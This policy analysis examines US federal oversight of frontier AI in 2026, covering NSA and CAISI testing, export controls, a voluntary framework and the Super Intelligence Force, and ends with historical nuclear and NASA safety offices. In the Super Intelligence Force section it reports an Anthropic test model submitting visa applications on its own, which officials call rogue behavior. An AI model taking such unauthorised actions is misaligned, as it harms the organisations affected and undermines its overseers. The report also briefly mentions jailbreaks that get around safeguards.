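| 3(a) | Build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set the threshold | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Chief of staff through the cyber director, science adviser, Commerce through NIST | 1 August |
| 3(a) | Make the final determination | NSA director | Cyber director, science adviser, CISA, others at the Pentagon | No date |
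| 3(b) | Design the voluntary framework with developers | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Same as for the classified test | 1 August |

The wording of the final determination is loose. Read literally, it has the NSA director decide the threshold at which a model counts as covered. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) interprets it as giving the director the final say over which models meet the threshold. On either reading the NSA decides, and Commerce is not among those the director must consult.

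Under clause 3(b), a developer may ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early to strengthen their own defences. The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public release comes later.

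Under clause 3(c), none of this authorises a compulsory licence, clearance or permit, and the order sets no penalty for staying out. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned their clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies outside the framework might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Under Section 5, the order takes no legal power away from any agency and creates no right enforceable in court, so an outside group could not sue over a missed test the way environmental groups did over the late climate assessment.

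The order mentions the cyber director, Cairncross, in five places but does not put him in charge of anything. Under its main clause on testing, the agencies consult the chief of staff through him but do not consult him in his own right. CSIS thought it odd that the Treasury would run a cybersecurity clearinghouse while ONCD, the Defense Department and Homeland Security, where most of the expertise lies, would only advise on it. It suspected that the Treasury was chosen because of Bessent's energetic dealings with the industry, and it read Wiles's role as putting political judgement ahead of technical skill.

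Only cyber abilities count towards the threshold. A model that could help someone make a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered. CAISI tests for that danger, but the order does not mention CAISI.

Reporters asked why the order left out CAISI. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, answered in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that many agencies were helping carry out Trump's AI agenda, which she called a "whole-of-government effort". Commerce would not answer questions about CAISI's absence. Huston's reply is fair in that Commerce has a consulting role through NIST and a president may divide work as he likes. But it does not explain why the order names at least eight other officials and omits the only office that had agreements to test all five developers' models.

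### The case for classified testing

Secret testing by a security agency has advantages. The NSA has far more cybersecurity expertise and money than CAISI, and its staff know which flaws foreign governments are looking for. A detailed public report on what a model can break into might help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact test could train a model to look weak on it. Some dangers are hard for anyone outside government to measure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave Gold the example of a model that knows classified information and might leak it.

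Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, made part of this case in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. Budd (2026) called the NSA's expertise critical and warned that adversaries might steal models or corrupt their training data. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together.

The agreements of 5 May provided for classified testing and for evaluators from other agencies, and Gold's sources said the NSA already worked with CAISI. The government could therefore have had secret tests without choosing between the two. Some officials told Gold that CAISI was the only agency with the right staff, and that the NSA's rules for handling sensitive information would get in the way. Another difficulty is that the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it might want to use a model that is very good at finding flaws, even though the model is a danger to be contained.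 Outsiders can't check a classified judgement about which consideration prevailed. Frazier and Rozenshtein raised the related problem that a benchmark the public can't see lets officials favour some companies over others when they help choose the trusted partners.

A national security directive issued around the same time gave the security agencies more of this work. It called for a partnership with frontier AI companies, including joint attempts to break AI systems, and for standard methods of testing national security AI, both by October.

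### CAISI goes quiet

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted that the Journal's sources were unnamed. Gold's sources said that CAISI also had to stop communicating with the public and could not attend meetings with other agencies. If so, the government's most experienced testers may have missed discussions about how to test. The ban cannot have been complete, though, because Fall later joined administration officials in technical talks with Anthropic.

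In a letter dated 26 June, Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He pointed out that the reports had served the administration's aims. CAISI's evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published in September 2025 and on 1 May 2026, had shown security weaknesses that would steer American businesses away from Chinese products.

CAISI had few means of resisting. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and it had borrowed another $10 million, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. Like CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute lacks regulatory powers, but it is larger and better connected.

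| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly money | About $15 million, a third of it borrowed | Almost six times as much, according to Transformer |
| Staff | About 30 | At least three times as many |
| Power to compel developers | None | None |
| Ties to senior officials | Sits inside NIST, within Commerce | Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI |

The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the ratio at about eight to one because it counts only the $10 million from Congress. Both ratios imply a British budget of about $80 million to $90 million.

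Transformer found that the safety documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none, although both companies are American. Some of CAISI's findings may have stayed private, but its budget is one-sixth the size of the British institute's, which would explain much of the difference.

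The office also lost people. Fall resigned after a few months, and NIST's director also became its acting head. In August Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick to ask why CAISI had no permanent head. Transformer had listed Paul Christiano, a researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, as CAISI's head of AI safety. In August Gold described him as a former adviser to the centre.

### The export ban and its reversal

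Around the time of the June order, Commerce used export controls, a much stronger power than any in the order. These controls let the department restrict the supply of American technology to foreigners. It applied them to Mythos and to Fable, the version of Mythos meant for the public, because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic had to withdraw both models. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, its newest model, to government-approved partners.

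Anthropic called the government's action overblown and without technical basis, and OpenAI said the approach could not last. The administration settled both disputes within weeks, and the models went on general release.

CAISI had the technical knowledge to judge whether Anthropic was right. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. But Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome. According to a Politico report it cites, the first officials to weigh in were Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, the head of Commerce's export office and three White House aides. Fall met Anthropic the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to restore access, while Hassett's deputy, Ryan Baasch, argued for terms closer to what Sacks wanted.

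Most of these names come from anonymous accounts, so each person's exact influence is uncertain. Only Commerce had the legal authority to impose or lift the controls, but Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had no authority over exports, helped get them lifted. He had been the most worried senior official in May but was soon among those pushing to reopen the models, perhaps because banks wanted to use Mythos to find their own weaknesses. According to the sources, senior officials negotiated the outcome, and no published test result settled the question.

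### Testing before release

The administration announced on 3 August, two days after the deadline, that the voluntary framework was complete. It did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Companies were using the framework by September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review.

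Commerce's testing office, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was also involved again. Reuters, in the October story that CNA carried, described it as having a role in the framework. Two people told Transformer that the office had kept evaluating models throughout the dispute. That was a better result than the quarrels of May suggested, though the order had little to do with it. In June, CSIS noted that the main developers already had agreements with the office, then called CAISI, and expected the framework to change little about how they dealt with the government.

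The agreements depend on the companies' goodwill and the patience of whoever runs Commerce and the White House. In October an unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce for a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The next month two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been reporting to the White House informally. Some critics feared that the White House would soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hoped that working closer to Trump would bring the centre more money and attention. Bills to give the centre a legal footing had not passed.

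### Publication

Publication suffered most in the dispute. In May, developers, hospitals and members of Congress could read CAISI's findings on a Chinese model. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, and both Congress and OpenAI had complained about its treatment. The Journal's sources had described the June instruction as a pause while the government carried out the order, but the pause continued after the framework was complete.

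The framework is secret. According to CBS News, it does not require the release of results or even the names of participating companies. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had seen it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for safety because the British institute has been publishing findings that its American counterpart can't. If the framework limited the British institute's access, fewer outside testers would see American models before release.

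Security concerns would justify withholding the details of an attack that a model can carry out, but it is much harder to see what an adversary would gain from a list of participating companies or from learning that the government had tested a model.

### The power to delay

No order gave anyone formal power to delay a release, but the government delayed several. In July *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews republished, cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that officials were deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models first. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that it approved private companies' releases. Both accounts can be literally true, because a company that waits when asked has not been formally refused.

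Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, roughly what Sacks warned against in a May phone call to Trump. A developer that ignores the 30-day period breaks no rule, but the withdrawal of Mythos and Fable showed that Commerce can stop it by other means.

The weakness of this arrangement for safety is that CAISI runs the tests but cannot hold a model back. If it finds a serious danger, it can tell Commerce, the White House and the developer. The officials who can block the model are also responsible for banks, trade or the race with China, and they can allow its release without explaining which of those interests decided the matter.

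## The Super Intelligence Force: an intelligence chief as AI czar

Six months after David Sacks left, Trump chose another AI czar, this time the head of an agency. On 4 October 2026 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Five days before the announcement, he had ordered agencies to use the term in official communications, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Clayton kept his intelligence post, so he is dual-hatted, which means he holds two official posts and answers to two institutions.

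### Members and term

Three other officials lead the force with Clayton, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). They are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. The charter makes all three vice chairs, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. That article also lists Vice President JD Vance and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as members, and Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary.

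Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* gives short biographies of the four leaders. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term. Kupor was a managing partner at the large venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Michael was Uber's chief business officer, and Ferguson was a Senate lawyer. They know finance, law and the technology business, but they will need to rely on the government's testers to judge the dangers of a particular model.

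The members also disagree about how much oversight AI needs. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that Bessent and Susie Wiles, then the chief of staff, had worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight, while Sacks and Michael were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. By November Stephen Miller held that job, so Wiles, one of the main supporters of oversight, had left the reporting line within weeks.

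The force has 120 days, but accounts differ on when they began. MeriTalk (2026) counts from Trump's announcement, which would put the deadline at 1 February 2027. Semafor's Ashley Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, counts the 120 days from the force's first official meeting on Thursday 15 October, when it adopted its charter. The White House's summary of the meeting also said that the force was formally established that day for 120 days. The term would then end on 12 February 2027, which is the better-supported date. Trump could extend the term.

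Clayton's group must give Trump a report by the end of the term. Hindustan Times says the report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation.

### Who does which job

Clayton described the division of work to CNBC the day after the first meeting. A Reuters report carried by CNA combined his remarks with the White House summary.

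| Job | Who leads it | Main post |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the companies' voluntary accord into practice | Clayton and Sean Cairncross | Director of National Intelligence; national cyber director until November |
| Incident reporting and response | Michael | Under secretary of defence for research and engineering |
| Critical infrastructure | Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management |
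| Law enforcement and responsibility | Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC |
| Risk study | Sacks | Co-chair of the president's outside science advisers |

The Labor Department will receive reports on the effects on jobs and the economy.

Michael's job matters most for safety. He is to develop ways for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. But Anthropic would be sending these warnings to a senior official of the Pentagon, which declared the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Anthropic might reasonably fear that the Pentagon would use the warnings against it.

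Kupor has the opposite problem. His agency has no stake in how the government protects banks or power grids, so he can be fairly neutral, but it has no special knowledge of them or power over them. Homeland Security and the Treasury already work to protect them. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that Cairncross had presented a group in July in which AI developers and providers of essential services share the software flaws they find. Kupor told Curi that he would begin by asking the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries for their views. That is a sensible start for a newcomer, though some of those companies may now be giving the same answers to both efforts.

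The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology will write the risk study, which will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". Biosecurity is a useful addition because, under the June order, only cyber abilities determined which models needed testing. But Sacks, who leads the study, had dismissed fears about AI as a "panic" weeks before. It will be worth checking who wrote each part and whether the council had access to the government's test results.

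### Money, powers and the Commerce Department

As far as the public record shows, the force has no budget or staff of its own, so its members have to use those of their agencies. No law establishes it either. According to STL.News, which relays Reuters, the force will look at how the government could use its existing powers to respond better to AI incidents.

Those powers belong to individual agencies. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The FTC can act against companies that deceive or unfairly harm consumers, which might give the voluntary accord some legal force. If a company falsely told its customers that an outside auditor had checked its models, the FTC could bring a deception case. But the FTC has no general power to license models or require tests before release, and it usually acts after the harm is done.

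No Commerce official leads any of the force's committees, although the department has the export powers and, at CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the government's most experienced civilian testers. Two days after Trump's announcement, Curi reported that Commerce was still running the voluntary model reviews and had used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and now Google.

This leaves the testers outside the group that will recommend what the government should do with their results. Kupor told Curi that the force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies, but it was too early to know. Commerce would have a strong claim to part of that work, but it would have to persuade a panel led by its rivals.

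### The demand on Anthropic

The force issued its first instructions before it had a charter. Ashley Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported on 13 October that the force was telling AI companies to report and immediately fix any "rogue behavior" by their products. An incident at Anthropic prompted the instructions. A State Department spokesman said a model the company was testing had submitted visa applications. The New York Times, as cited by MeriTalk, reported 20 incomplete applications between May and August.

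On 17 October Clayton said in a television interview that the force had immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. He said that a company could not blame an autonomous system and that "if your product does that, you are responsible". He also said Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the four leaders warned all AI companies that week that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs.

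These were the strongest words any AI czar had used towards the industry, and the force soon said what it wanted done. But it had only a voluntary accord to rely on, not a law. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reported that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Anthropic also had reason to cooperate because Commerce had forced it to withdraw two models a few months earlier.

The incident also shows why the force is considering a legal duty to report. The last of the applications dates from August, and the force made its demand in mid-October, at least six weeks later. It is unclear how much of that delay was due to the company or the government. A law with a fixed reporting deadline would make that easier to determine. Hindustan Times says the charter covers whether companies should have to notify the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards, and MeriTalk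 reported that mandatory reporting was under consideration.

### Deadlines for the companies

The force's most concrete work has been on the accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes its main steps. Each company would adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent outside auditor to assess whether they worked, and set up a board committee to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors. The accord also states that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and promised to name someone to oversee it.

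The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Microsoft did not sign, though it agreed in May to let CAISI test its models. Meta and Nvidia signed but had not been part of the May testing agreements. The government therefore has two voluntary schemes with different members.

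On 3 December members of the force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that would stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

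Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that called the accord nonbinding but said the meeting "adds heft" to it. That seems fair, because Koskinen's Year 2000 campaign worked partly because anyone could see whether agencies had met their deadlines, and it will be easy to check whether OpenAI or Meta has hired an auditor. Both dates also fall before 12 February, so the force can tell Trump who missed them.

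It will be much harder to judge whether the audits are any good. The companies set their own minimum standards, and they will choose their auditors a month before they have to settle those standards. The controls must also cover "critical areas" not fully defined by the time of the meeting, according to IT之家's Chinese summary of Semafor's reporting, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). A company could meet every deadline by defining those areas narrowly and choosing an auditor who checked nothing else.

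The accord's working group also lost one of its two leaders when the White House removed Cairncross before the December meeting. It is unclear whether Kirsten Davies, the acting cyber director, took over his part of the work.

### The Justice Department's own task force

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, separate from Clayton's, though some news reports use the same name for both. Attorney General Todd Blanche said it would help the department work with Clayton, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, who both report to Blanche, lead the task force.

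The law firm Bracewell described the founding memo, dated 13 October, in Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The memo gives the group six functions:

- organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI;
- keep its investigations from colliding;
- recommend enforcement priorities;
- act as the main point of contact with Clayton's force and other agencies;
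- absorb an earlier AI task force from January 2026 and coordinate the department's own civil lawsuits on AI;
- write guidance on prosecutions and compliance, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

The group can also ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation, and again before they seek charges or settle.

A single contact should help Clayton, who cannot bring a case himself. But the Justice Department keeps control of its cases, and the memo deals mainly with foreign spies, criminal organisations and fraud. A well-meaning company whose model breaks into a government website does not fit neatly into those categories. The notice rule could speed up a case by bringing in the right experts, or let senior officials slow one down before prosecutors file charges. Ferguson's law enforcement committee also has to work with a department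 that now has its own coordinator for the same subject.

### A czar with an agency behind him

By appointing Clayton, Trump followed Tom Ridge's advice to choose a czar who already runs an agency. Clayton reports to the president, and his intelligence post gives him staff, secure facilities and information about foreign AI programmes that a White House adviser would have to request. The Senate confirmed him as intelligence director, so Congress has a better chance of questioning him than it had with Sacks.

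Curi reported that officials expected Clayton to bring the same cohesion to the force that he brings to the intelligence agencies. That experience is relevant because he doesn't fully command those agencies either. But Dennis Blair, who held the same post, lost his dispute with the CIA, and Clayton has less legal authority over Commerce or the Treasury than Blair had over the CIA.

The larger difficulty is that his own agency had an interest in the dispute. The cyber director's plan in the spring would have put a testing centre in the intelligence director's office. Clayton had no part in that fight as director, since he took office on 3 August. But agency heads are expected to defend their agencies, so Commerce has reason to doubt that he would be neutral if the idea returned. The NSA, part of the intelligence community Clayton heads, also decides which models the June framework covers.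 If Commerce's testers thought the NSA had set the threshold too high, their complaint would go to a force whose chair is the NSA's natural ally.

Clayton also inherits the NSA's conflict between exploiting dangerous abilities and containing them. At the December meeting, for example, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, the codes that protect data. That assessment may well be right, but the agencies best placed to judge it also work to break those codes.

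So far there is little evidence of bias. The model reviews were still at Commerce in October, and that month's plan to move three of the centre's officials would have put them under Kratsios and Cairncross, not Clayton. Clayton's public remarks have been about making companies responsible, which reflects his time at the SEC more than intelligence work. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", a view he shares with the president who appointed him. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that he said at his confirmation hearing that when something is both an opportunity and a threat, "you better get your arms around it".

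Requiring the chair to step aside when his own agency is a party to a dispute would remove some of the doubt. Banning him from holding a second post, as the drug czar is banned, would make him more neutral but take away the agency that gives Clayton much of his influence.

### Kupor's defence and the critics in Congress

Speaking to Curi, Kupor defended the force's approach. He rejected the charge that the administration was, in Curi's words, "asleep at the wheel", and argued that rigid laws could become obsolete almost immediately. He said the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build rules on it that had unintended consequences. He thought it normal for officials to disagree and said everyone shared the president's aim of winning. He also said that innovation could not be held up, but that the force had to take people's anxieties seriously.

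He has a point about technical rules. A law that listed dangerous abilities in 2024 would have missed some that worried officials in 2026. But Congress can write the duty into law and leave the details to an agency, as it did with Homeland Security's directives on federal networks. And a duty to report a break-in within a set number of days would not become obsolete with the next model.

Kupor and other officials also believe that outside audits and direct reports to company boards carry securities-law consequences severe enough to rival government oversight. The threat of lawsuits could make boards take the reports seriously, because a director who has read an auditor's warning is in a difficult position if the company then tells investors that all is well. But securities law protects investors from misleading statements, so a company could disclose a danger in full and release the model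 anyway. People who own no shares would have no claim under that law.

Two House Democrats objected to the force itself. Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or be a public relations exercise. The December deadlines partly address Gottheimer's concern, since having an auditor under contract is a concrete step, but the protection this provides depends on standards the companies have yet to write.

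Trahan's criticism is harder to answer. Trump can end or extend the force as he likes, and it has already outlasted one of its working-group leaders and the chief of staff it first reported to. Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to committees of the companies' own boards. Unless the force's recommendations change that, no government official will have a clear duty to read the reports after 12 February.

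## How safety offices have survived inside contested programmes

Some safety offices have had more protection than Clayton's force, and a few have worked for decades beside richer or more urgent programmes.

A programme manager who wants to escape a safety objection can abolish the office that raised it, cut its budget, replace its head, go ahead anyway or keep the objection quiet. Five protections guard against these moves. Under a separate legal mandate, the office gets its job from a law rather than from the programme's managers. Separate funding means the programme doesn't set the office's budget. A fixed term keeps the head in place for a set number of years. The power to withhold approval means work cannot lawfully start until the office signs. The right to publish lets the office report its findings without the programme's permission.

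Four American cases had different combinations of these.

| Protection | Atomic Energy Commission's safety staff, before 1974 | Naval Reactors | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | NASA's safety staff, before 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate legal mandate | No | Yes, for the whole programme | Yes | No |
| Separate money | No | Controls the programme's budget | Yes | Mostly no |
| Fixed term | Only for the commissioners | Eight years | Five years | No |
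| Power to withhold approval | Only the commissioners could refuse a licence | Yes | No | No, managers could overrule it |
| Right to publish | Only for an advisory committee, from 1957 | No | Yes | No |

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors. It made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging and licensing the new industry.

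The two jobs soon came into conflict. In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of scientists and engineers, reported that June that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The commissioners granted a construction permit in August anyway and refused to publish the report. The next year Congress established the committee in law and required the AEC to publish the committee's reports on licence applications. In October 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

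A later dispute was over who controlled the money for safety research. Reactors have emergency systems that flood the core with water if a cooling pipe breaks. In small tests around 1970, most of the water failed to reach the core. The AEC issued interim rules in 1971 and opened hearings on them in January 1972, where some of its own researchers testified that they doubted the rules were strict enough. The regulators could not easily settle the question, because the division that developed new reactors controlled the research money. Its director, Milton Shaw, cared most about the breeder reactor, a design that produces more fuel than it uses, and safety research on ordinary reactors was underfunded. In 1973 the AEC's chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division, and he resigned.

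Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974. The act gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and created a research office within it. Development work went to an agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

The split has lasted half a century, but the regulator has come under pressure again. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without stating a cause. According to the American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025), House Democrats wrote in August that an official on loan from the Energy Department had reportedly told the NRC to "rubber stamp" reactor projects, and that the department's staff had pushed senior people out. These allegations come from the president's opponents and rest partly on press reports.

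The NRC lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators at a hearing covered in FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The White House wanted to cut the agency's appropriations by another 8.1 per cent. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, promised that there would be no rubber-stamping and said that the NRC would use the Energy Department's fuel tests instead of repeating them, but he did not answer directly when senators asked how it would check the data. Reusing good data saves time, but it also makes the regulator depend on tests by a department that wants the reactors built, which was part of the AEC's problem.

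### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, the office that runs the Navy's reactors, also builds and checks them. Yet the Navy says it has never had a reactor accident, and other agencies treat the programme as a model.

Hyman Rickover, the founder of Naval Reactors, held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission from 1949. At first his protection was political. Navy boards passed him over for promotion in 1951 and 1952, which would have forced him to retire in 1953. The Senate Armed Services Committee then held up the promotions of 39 other captains until the Navy convened a board that promoted him. Rickover stayed for almost three more decades, until John Lehman, the navy secretary, persuaded Ronald Reagan not to renew his appointment.

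Reagan's Executive Order 12344 turned Rickover's personal position into a formal one when it took effect on 1 February 1982, the day after Rickover left. The order's text, in Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, puts one director in charge of both the Navy's and the Energy Department's parts of the programme for an eight-year term. The president must approve the appointment, and the two secretaries can end the term early only if both agree. The director reports to the Chief of Naval Operations and, through an assistant secretary, to the energy secretary, and has direct access to both departments' secretaries.

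The director sets and enforces the safety standards and has a say in choosing the reactors' operators. A navy secretary who wanted a submarine at sea sooner could not replace the director without persuading the energy secretary, who has no reason to care about the Navy's schedule. The director's second post therefore makes removal harder, whereas Clayton's two posts raise doubts about his neutrality.

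Congress put the president's order into law in 1984, so no president can now cancel it alone. In December 2025 Congress moved the provision, which keeps the order in force "until changed by law", to another part of the U.S. Code.

The eight-year term of the director of Naval Reactors is less secure than it looks. John Richardson left in 2015, after less than three years, when Barack Obama made him Chief of Naval Operations. Nobody suggested that Obama was trying to get rid of him, but a president could use a promotion to do that.

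Naval Reactors is also a poor model for an office that checks someone else's programme. Its director runs the programme, so the five protections defend his judgement against outsiders and do nothing to correct it. The AEC also ran a programme while overseeing its safety, and did badly. The Navy has done better probably partly because its director is responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, and crews live a few yards from it, whereas the AEC wanted utilities to buy reactors quickly. Outsiders can't examine much of the record, because the work is secret and the law that created the nuclear safety board excludes naval reactors from its jurisdiction.

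### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants do not need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) quotes a law that describes the energy secretary as "operator and regulator" of these sites. In 1988 Congress created a separate board to advise the secretary on their safety. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), creating the board may have been an admission that internal overseers might trade safety against production.

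The board has about 110 staff to oversee roughly 100 facilities at ten sites, and its five members need Senate confirmation. It must publish its recommendations, and the secretary must answer them in writing, but it cannot write rules, fine anyone or stop work. It also posts its inspectors' reports online, weekly for the five sites where they are based and monthly for the others.

The board needs evidence for what it publishes, so the law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information it considers necessary. The Energy Department has twice tried to narrow this right. In 2018 it issued an order limiting the board's access, and Congress strengthened the law the following year. In July 2025 the board told Congress that the department had not denied it any information in the previous six months (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2025). A year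 later the board listed eight refusals in six months and called its problems with access the most significant in its history (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

Some of the refusals followed a memo of 10 March 2026, in which two senior officials asserted that the energy secretary could turn down requests outside the board's jurisdiction. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) replied in an April letter to the secretary, Chris Wright, that the law lets him refuse access only to people who lack a security clearance or don't need the access for their duties.

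The clearest examples come from Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. The board wanted to review the electrical testers that workers rely on to keep stray current out of nuclear explosives. The department's nuclear weapons agency answered some questions, then stopped sending documents while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction over the review. It also withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules, saying the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes".

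The Energy Department has a case on some points. Congress limited the board to defence nuclear facilities, and officials said some of the meetings they closed were largely about other buildings. Sosson, who holds one of the two posts whose occupants signed the March memo, says the department typically gives the board more than 3,000 documents a year. But if the department decides what falls within the board's jurisdiction, it controls what its own reviewers may see.

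The refusals began when the board was at its weakest. It needs three members for a quorum, which it lost in January 2025. GAO reported that after a year without a quorum, the board could offer only non-binding advice and could not make formal recommendations or hold hearings. Thomas Summers finished his term in October 2025, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). Some Energy Department officials then argued that they did not have to answer certain requests because the board had no quorum.

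This happened without anyone dismissing a member. Since late 2019, the law has barred most members from staying on after their terms end. Board officials told GAO that the change was meant to ensure turnover among members who did not cooperate with each other. It takes more than a year to nominate and confirm a replacement, and the board has not had all five members since 2017.

Because the board has the right to publish its letters, Congress and the public have a dated list of what the department refused to hand over, with the board's reasons for wanting each item. But the list did not restore the board's access to the files. In November 2026, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board still lacked full access to the department's nuclear site in Nevada. The board also cannot withhold approval, so Pantex did not have to wait for the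 review of the testers.

### NASA after Columbia

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, and shuttle managers stopped the requests. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that NASA's safety staff had been present at key meetings and said little. It attributed this partly to how NASA was organised. The agency's safety offices had no legal mandate, only internal rules, and depended on the shuttle programme for much of their money. The commission on the Challenger disaster had called for a more independent safety office in 1986. NASA then set one up at headquarters, but gave it no direct control of the safety staff who worked on the shuttle.

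The Columbia investigators studied Naval Reactors as one of their models. They recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. They also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own funding and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

NASA created the technical authority in 2005. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, reorganised it within about a year so that it ran through the directors of NASA's field centres. This made it less independent than the investigators had intended, but it largely kept the programmes from controlling the engineers' pay.

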